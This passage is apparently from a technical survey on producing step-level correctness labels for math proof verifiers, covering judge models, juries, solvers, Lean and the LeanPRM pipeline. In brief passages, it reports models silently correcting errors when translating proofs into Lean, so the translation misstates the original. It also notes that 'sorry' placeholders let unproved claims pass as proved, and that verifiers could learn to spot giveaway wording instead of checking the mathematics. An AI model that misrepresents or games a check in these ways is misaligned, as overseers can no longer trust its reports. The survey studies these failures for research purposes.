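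In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a verifier to describe the flaws in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model reads the proof and the verifier's report, and assesses whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. This assessment is part of the verifier's reward during training, so the verifier is penalised for inventing flaws even when its score is right.

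They also use the check to label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes many reports on each proof, and a report of a flaw counts only if most of the second-level checks confirm it. A proof gets a low score if enough reports of flaws are confirmed, and passes if none are.

Checking a reported error is usually easier than finding one. Finding the error in the running example requires considering every step, but checking the complaint "15 is in both lists" only requires looking at two short lists. Checking can remove false alarms, but it can't recover errors that were never reported.

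### Scores of newer judges

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026. IMO-GradingBench contains human-graded proofs of olympiad problems, and LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 proofs labeled by Lean. The LeanPRM-Bench score is the share of proofs on which the judge gets every label right. The ProcessBench column uses F, and the other two columns use balanced accuracy on whole solutions.

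| Judge | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench | LeanPRM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 80.7 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 75.3 |

GPT-5's 89.7 in the 2025 table is higher than any of the new *Hard2Verify* scores, but the two studies used different prompts and settings, so the gap does not show that judges have got worse. The newer prompt, for instance, does not define "correct", which leaves it unclear whether a true but poorly justified step should pass. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran through Codex, a coding tool that adds its own instructions. Changing the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points but made little difference to GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 on single steps with *Hard2Verify*'s prompt and 83.9 with the longer prompt that Wang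 and colleagues wrote.

### Juries and shared blind spots

A panel of models should catch more errors than any one member if the models make different mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' study, a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored 81.7 on *Hard2Verify*, eight points above its best member. But three copies of gpt-oss-120B gained even more, so much of the benefit seems to come from pooling several readings rather than from using different models. Adding GPT-5.4 to the mixed panel raised the score to 84.4, barely above the 83.9 that GPT-5.4 achieved alone.

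The best evidence for using different models concerns final answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had several models solve each problem independently and chose the answer most of them gave. This works well when wrong answers are scattered. The remaining danger is that every model gives the same wrong answer, and Liu expresses its probability for M models as

Pr(all M are wrong) × sᴹ,

where s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most common wrong answer. The measured rate was zero on AIME problems, where a wrong answer can be almost any whole number up to 999. It was 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

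A step label of "correct" or "incorrect" has only one wrong value, so s = 1 and judges who are all wrong always agree. Unanimous agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence for a step label than for a numerical answer.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that, in one run each on LeanPRM-Bench, the four commercial models all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their errors had been independent, error rates of 20% to 28% would have produced fewer than one such proof on average.

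Not all of these 26 cases are blind spots. Some follow from the checker's conventions, such as the unfinished proof described earlier, and some proofs may be harder for any judge. The models also sometimes made different mistakes. One proof had to show that any 1,985 numbers with only small prime factors include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Lean's labels put the first error at step 5, which states a count without justifying it. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not object until step 6. A discussion might have led the first two to notice the problem, but all four had accepted step 5.

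Researchers often send human experts only the steps on which the model judges disagree, which saves time but misses errors that the judges share. A safer plan is to have the experts also check a random sample of the steps that every judge accepted.

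## Labels from programs, solvers and formal proofs

Judge models can miss the same errors, and experts disagree about hard proofs. For calculations, puzzles with exact rules, and proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can instead check each step against fixed rules. The resulting labels are very reliable about what the program checked, but that may differ from what the researcher wants to know. Certifying that a statement is true is also much easier than collecting statements that are certainly false.

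### Recomputing each step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, the researchers had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, evaluate arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) expressions with 3 to 10 operators. After each step, they prompted the model to write out the simplified expression. For example, the step 3 + 5 = 8 should turn (3 + 5) × 2 into 8 × 2. A program computed the values of the original and simplified expressions, and labelled the step correct if they were equal.

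A false step can pass this test if it preserves the value. In "(True and False) or True", a step might wrongly simplify "True and False" to True. The result, "True or True", has the same value as the original. The researchers therefore also had a judge model label every step, and kept only the steps where the program's label matched the judge's.

After filtering, only 1.2% of 155,434 arithmetic steps and 0.2% of 126,624 Boolean steps were wrong. The filter seems to have removed many other errors. The model gave wrong answers to about 9,000 (23%) of the 40,000 arithmetic expressions that the researchers generated, and each wrong answer must involve at least one error. Yet the final arithmetic data contain only about 1,900 wrong steps, which are probably the clearest cases.

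Programs also have intermediate values that a computer can record. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) logged every variable while Python programs ran. One of their examples adds up the numbers in a table, but stops reading a row when it reaches −1. If the total is 6 before the row [10, −1, 5], it is 16 afterwards. Such a log can show whether any claim in a trace about a variable's value at a given point is correct.

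Gao and colleagues used the logs to test models on 243 questions about intermediate values. When GPT-5 reasoned in writing, it scored 87.9% on a test of final outputs that required correct predictions for every version of a program, but it correctly answered only 64.9% of the questions about intermediate values. Those questions targeted nested loops and complicated conditions, so the gap does not prove that the model reached its correct outputs by faulty reasoning.

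### Planning problems

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal, a set of actions, and a rule δ(s, a) that gives the new state after action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) treats each action as a reasoning step. At each state, a program samples several random actions, labels them, and turns each into a sentence using a template. It then takes the first action of a shortest plan, which a separate planning program computes, and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

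The labels have five levels. The table illustrates them with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Sokoban is one of the eleven kinds of problem in the study.

| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rules forbid the action | Walking through a wall |
| 0.25 | The goal is now out of reach | Pushing a box into an unmarked corner |
| 0.5 | The best plan must return to an earlier state | Stepping away from a box and having to step back |
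| 0.75 | The action is legal but on no shortest plan | Taking a longer way round to a box |
| 1 | The action is on a shortest plan | Taking the shortest way to the box |

A score of 0 marks an invalid step, and the other four scores grade how useful a legal move is. Validity labels should therefore separate 0 from the other scores, because a cutoff in the middle of the scale would group legal dead ends with illegal moves.

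Pisano and Navigli generated about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 planning problems and added them to existing training data. On ProcessBench, this raised the average score of a verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels from 30.4 to 44.0, and that of one trained on PRM800K from 60.6 to 62.9. The score of the verifier from Zhang's team, whose training labels had already gone through a consensus filter, barely changed (73.5 to 73.6). The planning data seem to help most where the existing labels are poor. However, adding them also made the training sets larger, so some of the gain may have come from the number of examples rather than their kind.

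The benefit was larger outside mathematics. On science, medicine and logic questions from another benchmark, MR-Ben, the PRM800K verifier's average rose from 27.6 to 33.5. On a kind of planning problem absent from its training data, its score rose from 25.7 to 80.7. The sentences generated from templates are stiff, so Pisano and Navigli mixed them with more natural text.

### Checking steps with a solver

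FoVer, a method from Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, labels steps in formal logic with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. To test a step from premises p₁, …, pₖ to a conclusion q, the method checks whether

p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₖ ∧ ¬q

can be true. If it cannot, the premises force the conclusion and the step is valid.

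Suppose the known facts are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and a model has to prove C. Its first step derives B from A and "A implies B". Z3 finds no way for both premises to hold while B is false, so the step is correct. The second step derives C from B and "A implies B", which is the wrong implication. Both premises can hold while C is false, so the step is incorrect.

C is still true, because it follows from the original facts. Z3's label shows only whether C follows from the premises the model cited. For a probe that should recognise false statements, researchers would have to check the conclusion against all the known facts instead.

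For proofs, FoVer uses Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so Kamoi and colleagues ran it once per step and replaced the proofs of all the other steps with "sorry", a placeholder that makes the system accept a claim without proof. Each label therefore assumes that the earlier steps are right, so a valid inference from an earlier mistake counts as correct. But if the earlier claim contradicts the theorem's assumptions, Isabelle could accept a later step that has no real justification, because anything follows from a contradiction.

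The dataset has 40,000 steps written by two small models. Half the steps are wrong, and the dataset is split evenly between logic problems and formal proofs about grade-school word problems. Kamoi and colleagues trained the same two models on these labels and tested them on ordinary written solutions from ProcessBench. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Training raised it from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The baselines were the same models before any training as verifiers, so part of the gain may come from learning the task format.

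When the verifiers chose the best of seven solutions, the gains were smaller. Average accuracy in mathematics rose by 1.7 points with the Llama verifier and 1.4 with the Qwen verifier. On three reasoning tasks unlike the training data, the gains were 6 points with the Llama verifier and 1 point with the Qwen verifier.

Two examples show what the Llama verifier learned. In a scheduling problem, a witness saw Sarah at her office from 11am to 2pm, but a step in the solution gave those same hours as the time she could have visited an art show. The untrained model gave this step a score of 0.94, and the trained one gave it 0.06. In the second example, a step rounded 245/45 to 5.44 in a search for a whole number x. Training lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.68, although the rounding was harmless. Formal rules don't allow such approximations, and some of this strictness carried over to ordinary text.

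Checking steps separately also misses errors in the structure of a proof. Suppose a proof assumes A, the statement to be proved, and then concludes A. Each step follows if the previous ones are right, but the proof is invalid because its conclusion still depends on the assumption. Kamoi and colleagues left out logic problems that use assumptions, and suggest checking the whole proof as well as each step in such cases.

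### What Lean checks

A Lean proof begins with a *goal*, the statement to prove. Each *tactic* is a command that proves the current goal or replaces it with others. A `have` statement adds an intermediate claim with its own proof, so it works as a small lemma. The arithmetic of the running example could look like this:

```
theorem total : (3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 + 18) + (5 + 10 + 15 + 20) - 15 = 98 := by
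  have threes : 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 + 18 = 63 := by decide
  have fives : 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50 := by decide
  omega
```

The `have` lines correspond to steps 1 and 2 of the trace. The tactic `decide` proves a claim by computation, and `omega` proves statements about sums and differences of whole numbers.

Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof, which a small core program called the kernel checks. If the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions and Lean's axioms. The two lemmas are also true, because each has its own complete proof. But acceptance does not show that the theorem depends on them, and here `omega` could prove the theorem without either one.

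A failed proof can still contain valid steps. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) derive a label for each tactic from Lean's error messages. They point out that a tactic without an error is locally sound even if it doesn't help finish the proof. Proving the goals it leaves would prove the original goal.

A locally sound tactic can still be a mistake. Suppose the goal is to show that some number from 1 to 20 is divisible by both 3 and 5, and a tactic supplies 9. Lean accepts the tactic and changes the goal to proving that 9 is divisible by both. The error appears only when the next tactic tries to prove this, so that tactic is labeled wrong instead of the one that chose 9. Kim and Yun, who use the labels to train a prover, also count every tactic after the first error as wrong.

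### Collecting verified lemmas

Many recent provers break a theorem into lemmas and prove them separately, which produces large numbers of verified statements. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used this process to create training data:

1. A large general model wrote a proof sketch, a series of `have` statements that each ended in `sorry` (Lean has the same placeholder as Isabelle).
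2. A smaller model tried to prove each statement.
3. If it proved them all, a program combined the results into a complete proof.

They collected hundreds of hard problems on which the smaller model had failed to prove the whole theorem but succeeded on every part.

Lean can check a proof sketch before anyone proves its parts. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) gives the example of a theorem P(n) with two unproved lemmas, Q(n) and "Q(n) implies P(n)". Lean confirms that the lemmas together would prove the theorem. This result is a useful label for the plan, but not evidence that either lemma is true.

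Ren and colleagues write each lemma in two forms, one on its own and one with the earlier lemmas as premises. A proof of the second form shows only that the lemma is true if those premises are. Suppose a sketch of the running example begins with "no number from 1 to 20 is divisible by both 3 and 5" and continues with "the total is 113". The first claim is false, since 15 is divisible by both, but a prover can still derive the second claim from it because a false premise implies anything. A lemma should therefore get the label "true" only if the prover has also proved its premises.

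Several systems keep the records needed for this. The lemma pool in *Seed-Prover* (2025) stores each lemma's statement, proof, difficulty and dependencies. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) keeps separate records of whether a lemma has a proof and which theorems it should help to prove. It also forbids circular dependencies, so two unproved lemmas can't support each other.

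A prover normally stops at the first decomposition that works, but researchers who want labels have a reason to test the alternatives too. *Planning to Hammer* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Rocq, has a mode that tries every remaining decomposition and records the outcome of each. This produces several labelled plans for the same theorem but requires much more computation.

### Why false lemmas are harder to collect

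A lemma may be true even if a prover fails to prove it, because the prover may have missed a helpful theorem or run out of attempts. The system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) limits both the number of attempts and how many times it can split a lemma into smaller ones. In *Hilbert* (2025), the system just tries a different decomposition when it can't solve a lemma. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover that abandons lemmas the model itself judges unprovable. That may save time, but the model is then acting as a judge, with all the weaknesses described in the previous section.

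Researchers can get negative examples from three main sources, which provide evidence of quite different things.

| Source | Running example | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failing tactic | An attempt to prove that 9 is divisible by both 3 and 5 | This command fails at this point | Whether the lemma is false, and whether an earlier choice was to blame |
| Proved negation | "No number from 1 to 20 is divisible by both 3 and 5", refuted by 15 | The formal statement is false | Whether it matches the original claim |
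| True lemma that leads nowhere | "15 is odd" | The lemma is true | Whether another proof could use it |

Failing tactics are the easiest of these to produce. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) generates them by altering short correct proofs. One alteration replaces the name of an assumption with a name that doesn't exist, and another applies a fact about multiplication to a goal about addition. Lean rejects both proofs, although both theorems are true. A verifier trained on such data might learn little more than how to spot nonexistent names.

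Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, built a more tolerant checker for proofs in a very simple logical language. The checker overlooks minor surface slips and reports the first substantive error. Models could recognize many of these errors, since they often rejected an invalid inference from their own proof when they saw it on its own.

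A proved negation is the only one of the three that makes a statement certainly false. In the running example, a single number is enough:

```
theorem overlap : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, 1 ≤ n → n ≤ 20 → ¬ (3 ∣ n ∧ 5 ∣ n) := by
  intro h
  exact h 15 (by decide) (by decide) (by decide)
```

The first line is the negation of the claim that no n from 1 to 20 is divisible by both 3 and 5. The proof assumes that claim, applies it to 15, and checks by computation that 15 is in the range and divisible by both.

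The negation should cover the entire statement. Negating only the conclusion would give "every number from 1 to 20 is divisible by both 3 and 5", which is also false, so a prover could prove neither version and would fail to detect that the lemma is false. In its prover instructions, *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) recommends negating the whole theorem, including its assumptions, and forbids switching to a disproof merely because a proof seems hard.

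Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove every conjecture that it generates for a hard problem, 5,000 of them by default. The disproved ones would be good negative examples, since a model proposed them as plausible steps towards a real theorem. Researchers can also construct false statements deliberately. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) removes an assumption from a theorem and looks for a counterexample to what remains. For example, "a positive multiple of 3 below 15 is not a multiple of 5" is true, but if "below 15" is removed, 15 is a counterexample. The counterexample is needed to show that the new statement is false, because a theorem can remain true without one of its assumptions.

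Some lemmas will have neither a proof nor a disproof. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025), which applies Lean to business software, leaves such cases undetermined and sends them to a person. Discarding these lemmas is simpler but, as with disputed human labels, probably removes the subtlest errors from the data.

### Limits of formal labels

A Lean file that contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, compiles with only a warning, so a program that looks only for errors would count its theorems as proved. The command `#print axioms`, which appears at the end of Seed-Prover's example proofs, lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` introduces. Anyone who collects lemmas should run this check on each one.

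A more serious problem is that a formal statement may not express the intended claim. The theorem `total` above is about two particular lists of numbers, and it doesn't state that these are all the multiples of 3 and 5 up to 20. If the model had left 18 out of the first list and changed the total to 80, Lean would have accepted that too.

One of FoVer's examples has a similar fault. The formal version of a word problem implies that Simon was 57 in 2022, so he was 45 in 2010. But it calculates his age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to 57, which makes him more than 2,000 years old. A step that copies this formula received the label "correct" because it follows from the stated assumptions.

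Even specialists can miss such faults for a while. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a large project to formalise statistical theory, reports three wrong target statements that several rounds of AI review had missed. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve that both rises and falls. The AI agent kept failing to prove these statements and proposed ever more drastic changes to the proofs, until a person found counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking the statement whenever a `sorry` persists. Repeated failure is a good reason to look for a counterexample, but it does not prove that the statement is false.

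Proof steps can also expose a bad translation. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) compile each translated statement together with a translated proof, because a statement can be grammatically correct and still be wrong. They also turn Lean's messages into labels for training a verifier. However, when a step fails, the fault may lie in the statement, the proof, or the translation of either.

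Tactics also vary in how much reasoning they cover. Since `omega` can prove `total` by itself, a proof without the two `have` lines would have only one step and one label. A research-level proof can have the same problem if one powerful tactic replaces a page of argument. Asking the prover to write explicit lemmas gives more labels, but the choice of lemmas then determines which parts of the argument are labeled.

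Finally, many verified lemmas are of no interest. After days of work on one problem, Seed-Prover may have several thousand proved lemmas, of which it passes a few hundred to the final proof attempt. It removes those with short proofs and those that a judge model rates as unrelated to the problem, and ranks the rest partly by how often attempts to prove them succeed. Lemmas that it rarely proved often turned out to be crucial. These are reasonable ways to choose what to try next, but they only estimate how useful a lemma is, and low-ranked lemmas are still true.

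## Transferring Lean's verdicts to natural-language proofs

Lean checks formal code, but most of the proofs that researchers want to label are in prose. To use Lean's verdict as a label for a sentence, a person or a model has to write a formal statement with the same meaning, and Lean can't check whether the two match. Models often correct mistakes when they translate finished proofs, so LeanPRM, the system behind some results in earlier sections, instead has a model write each sentence together with its Lean code.

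### Why translation hides errors

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested whether models translate mistakes faithfully. They slightly altered correct written proofs and asked seven models to translate the results into Lean. For instance, they might change 2x = 14 to 2x = 16 in a proof that starts from 2x + 3 = 17. A faithful translation would keep the false equation so that Lean could reject it. In one real case, the altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², and the translation restored the original 2².

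Four theorem provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the altered number or symbol only 6.3% of the time on average. Two systems built to translate whole proofs kept it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. These figures exclude translations that contained neither the altered nor the original version. When Gui and colleagues deleted the justification for a claim, the models usually supplied a new one. The models were prompted to write code that compiles, which encourages such repairs, so other instructions might give more faithful translations.

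*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) argues that no formal proof can be completely faithful to a written one, because it has to fill gaps that the prose leaves open. Lean may then accept a step for a reason the writer never gave. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases from a system that checks students' written proofs. One step passed only because both sides of an equation reduced to 0, which was not the student's reason. Another passed because the prover had used the proof's final conclusion to establish it.

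Translations of single steps that pass a check can still be fairly reliable. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 steps that had passed a check by the solver Z3. Of the translations, 46 were faithful, three made a stronger claim than the original, and one changed the meaning. The review did not cover steps that failed the check, which would supply the negative labels.

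### How LeanPRM makes its labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, mostly from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. They processed each theorem as follows:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in short steps. Each step has a sentence of prose and the Lean code that carries it out, and the sentences have to read as a complete proof on their own.
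2. Lean checks the code. Since each piece of code has its own sentence, the first failure points to one sentence.
3. If the code fails, a second model reads the steps and Lean's error message, and decides whether the mathematics or only the code is at fault. If it blames the code, it gets one chance to fix it without changing the mathematics.
4. If the code compiles, the second model checks that the prose matches it.

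A proof that passes gets the label "correct" on every step. If a proof fails because its mathematics is wrong, only the steps before the failure get that label. The second model can also discard a proof, for example because the prose and the code describe different arguments.

The researchers don't give the first model Lean's output. With that feedback, it would fix its mistakes or abandon the proof, and they would lose the errors they want to label. They also never ask it to make a mistake, so the errors come from real attempts to prove the theorem.

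The final collection has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. Of these proofs, 6,370 are correct throughout and 4,264 contain an error. No person assigned the labels, but they don't depend on Lean alone, because a model decides whether the prose matches the code and whether a failure is mathematical.

The prompt forbids `sorry`, but the pipeline did not filter the first model's code for it. A later text search found one training proof that contained `sorry` and had the label "correct". The researchers did not check whether other proofs relied on `sorry` indirectly.

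### A published example

One theorem in the collection states that for every exponent k of at least 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The table gives a paraphrase of the model's attempt.

| Step | Prose | Lean code | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix an arbitrary bound N. | `intro N` | correct |
| 2 | Try n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. | `use 1` | correct |
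| 3 | Two things remain to be shown: 1 is greater than N, and 1 divides the sum. | `constructor` | correct |
| 4 | The first need not hold for every N, but try to derive it by direct evaluation. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | incorrect |
| 5 | The sum of the k-th powers is 1, and 1 divides 1. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | incorrect |

The proof fails because 1 is not greater than an arbitrary N. The labels correctly show that the proof is wrong and that Lean first rejects it at step 4. They are less satisfactory as labels for individual statements. The real mistake is the choice of n = 1 in step 2, which Lean accepts, just as it accepted 9 in the previous section's example. Step 5 is true and does not depend on step 4, but it is labeled incorrect because it comes after the first error.

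The model also reveals the flaw in step 4 by calling it "the weak point of this attempted construction", a phrase that the researchers' filters against giveaway wording missed. A verifier could learn to flag such phrases without checking any mathematics.

The second model has to detect steps that Lean rejects even though the mathematics is sound. In one example that the researchers excluded, the task was to prove that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. The proof correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but Lean rejected the step because it cited the corresponding library theorem in a form that this version of Lean's library did not accept.

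### What the audit found

To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs without seeing their labels. The proofs came from the pool as it stood before the final filter. The model gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in 20.

A second audit looked for the source of this disagreement. The pipeline sorts failures into ten classes, six for mathematical errors and four for faults in the formal code. Opus judged 30 flagged steps from each of six classes and counted a step as sound if it was true and adequately justified.

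| Class of first error | Type | Judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs before the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Formal | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Theorem misapplication | Formal | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | Formal | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Automation misuse | Formal | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

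The researchers then removed every proof whose first failure was on the formal side, about 36% of the incorrect ones. This was clearly right, but it left many sound steps labeled as errors. The two mathematical classes in the table make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs, and Opus judged 43% of their flagged steps sound. If the samples are representative, the first flagged step is sound in more than 900 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs. The later labels in those proofs are also unreliable, since they depend on the first.

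The true number could be lower, because Opus can miss errors. For example, in the proof about 1,985 numbers described earlier, it accepted the step whose count had no justification. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think that most of the steps judged sound in these two classes are correct, and that their Lean code failed for formal reasons.

LeanPRM's "correct" labels are therefore much more reliable than its "incorrect" ones. Anyone who needs false statements, for example for a probe, should confirm each step labeled "incorrect" in another way, such as by finding a counterexample or proving the negation.

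The correct and incorrect proofs also come largely from different collections. NuminaMath supplied 3,978 incorrect proofs and 1,334 correct ones, while Lean-Workbook supplied 284 incorrect and 4,787 correct. Guessing the overall verdict from the collection alone would be right for 84% of these proofs. To remove this shortcut, the researchers repeated examples during training until each source had equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs.

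### How well the trained verifiers work

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to label the steps of a written proof, with no Lean in its input. For comparison, they trained the same model on PRM800K's human labels, using the same recipe and number of updates. They trained another copy only to solve problems, to test whether general practice in mathematics would be enough.

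The table uses the same measures as the earlier table of newer judges, plus a PRMBench column that gives accuracy in finding the first error. None of LeanPRM-Bench's 200 theorems appear in the training data.

| Training of the 4B model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
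| PRM800K labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| LeanPRM labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |

Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not make it a better verifier. LeanPRM's labels helped most on the three benchmarks that contain proofs. They had almost no effect on ProcessBench, where the labelling conventions differ.

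The gain on LeanPRM-Bench is the hardest to interpret, because the test labels come from the same pipeline as the training labels. A verifier can score better by learning which sound steps tend to fail in Lean, while one that judged the mathematics perfectly would lose points on those steps. If 40 of the benchmark's 100 incorrect proofs had a wrong first-error label, a perfect verifier could score at most 80%, close to what the best commercial models achieved. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence because people labelled them.

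The practical benefit was modest when the verifier had to choose among proofs. For each of 30 olympiad problems, the researchers sampled 16 proofs and had the verifier pick one that it accepted. It picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only about 30% of the 16 sampled per problem were correct, so its choices were close to random.

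After training on LeanPRM, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 54.0 on LeanPRM-Bench and the one with 4 billion scored 74.7, but the one with 8 billion scored only slightly higher, at 75.0. The 8-billion model did worse than the 4-billion one on Hard2Verify, mainly because more of its answers had the wrong format.

The researchers did not train a verifier on a judge model's labels for the same proofs, which would have been an important comparison. LeanPRM contains proofs, while PRM800K contains solutions to problems with final answers, so the advantage over PRM800K could come from the kind of text as well as from Lean. All the errors come from Claude models, so a verifier trained on them may miss mistakes that other models make.

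### Checking finished steps one at a time

Other researchers still translate finished reasoning, but one step at a time. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, had GPT-4o turn each step of a solution into a Lean theorem, with the earlier results as assumptions and the step's conclusion as the goal. A separate prover then tried up to 16 times to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: no check was needed, the translation failed, the prover succeeded, or the prover failed.

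The method produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 (71%) of 43,652 steps from solutions to competition problems, and the prover proved 25,017 of those statements (81%). A small judge model rated 80.9% of the statements as well matched to the original step and 18.6% as poorly matched.

The states are only weakly related to whether a solution's final answer is correct. Of the steps that the prover proved, 56.7% came from solutions with correct final answers, compared with 40.4% of the steps it failed to prove. This is a crude test, since a wrong solution contains many correct steps, but Liu and colleagues agree that the states are too noisy to give each step a precise score.

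*Safe* therefore trained a tiny neural network to score each solution from its whole sequence of states. Choosing the best of five Llama 3.1 solutions to MATH problems by this score alone gave 55.1% accuracy, up from 49.1% for a single attempt. The Math-Shepherd verifier reached 58.1%, and combining the two scores gave 60.0%. *Safe* is thus useful as a second score for whole solutions, but it takes about four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model.

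*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the two ways a Lean result can be misleading. The first is that the prover may bypass the step being checked. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, proving c directly from a does not show that either step is valid. FaithSieve therefore has a model split each step into smaller inferences and record the assumptions and goal before and after each one.

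The second is that the formal statement may differ in meaning from the prose. In the running example, "no number from 1 to 20 is divisible by both 3 and 5" is false, but a translation that says "from 1 to 14" is true and easy to prove. A model compares the two versions and gives scores between 0 and 1 for the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning. FaithSieve combines them as

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning.

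If the score is too low, the system revises the translation. If the score stays too low, it ignores any Lean result. For suspicious steps, it tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. It treats a failed proof as inconclusive, not as evidence of an error.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 350 algebra and number theory proofs that GPT-4o had written and experts had labelled. The table shows the share of proofs in which GPT-5.4 found the exact first error or correctly reported that there were no errors.

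| Method | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the proof directly | 72.3% |
| Small inferences, no Lean | 75.7% |
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Full system with a looser check on meaning | 70.9% |
| Full system without small inferences | 60.9% |

With the looser check, GPT-5.4 did no better using Lean's results than judging the proof directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the full system scored 84.5%, compared with 75.0% for direct judging. The check on meaning is a model's judgement, so this approach still cannot mechanically guarantee that the prose is right.

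### Structured steps instead of full Lean proofs

LeanPRM relies on a strong model that can write prose and Lean together. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tried the same approach with a 7-billion-parameter model on logic problems, and it mostly failed. The answer was right and every step passed in only 13.77% of cases on one test set and 4.35% on a harder one. The proofs that compiled were often a single automatic command with little relation to the prose.

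In their alternative, PRoSFI, the model follows each step of prose with a short record that has four fields: a name for the step, the premises or earlier steps it uses, its conclusion in formal notation, and the logical rule it applies. For the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B", the record would list the two premises, the conclusion B and the rule *modus ponens*. A separate prover then checks that the conclusion follows, so the model never has to write a formal proof.

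Chen and colleagues used the results as a training reward. A response earns 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise. They then measured *soundness*, the share of responses that have both a right answer and valid reasoning according to a judge model.

| Training reward | Right answers, first set | Soundness, first set | Right answers, harder set | Soundness, harder set |
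|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Direct Lean | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

PRoSFI greatly improved the reasoning with no loss of accuracy. However, the problems suit the method unusually well, because the model receives the premises in formal notation and only has to formalize its own conclusions, in a simple logic that a solver can handle. The prose may also be unsound even when the record passes, because it may contain claims that the record leaves out.

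### Pseudo-formalization

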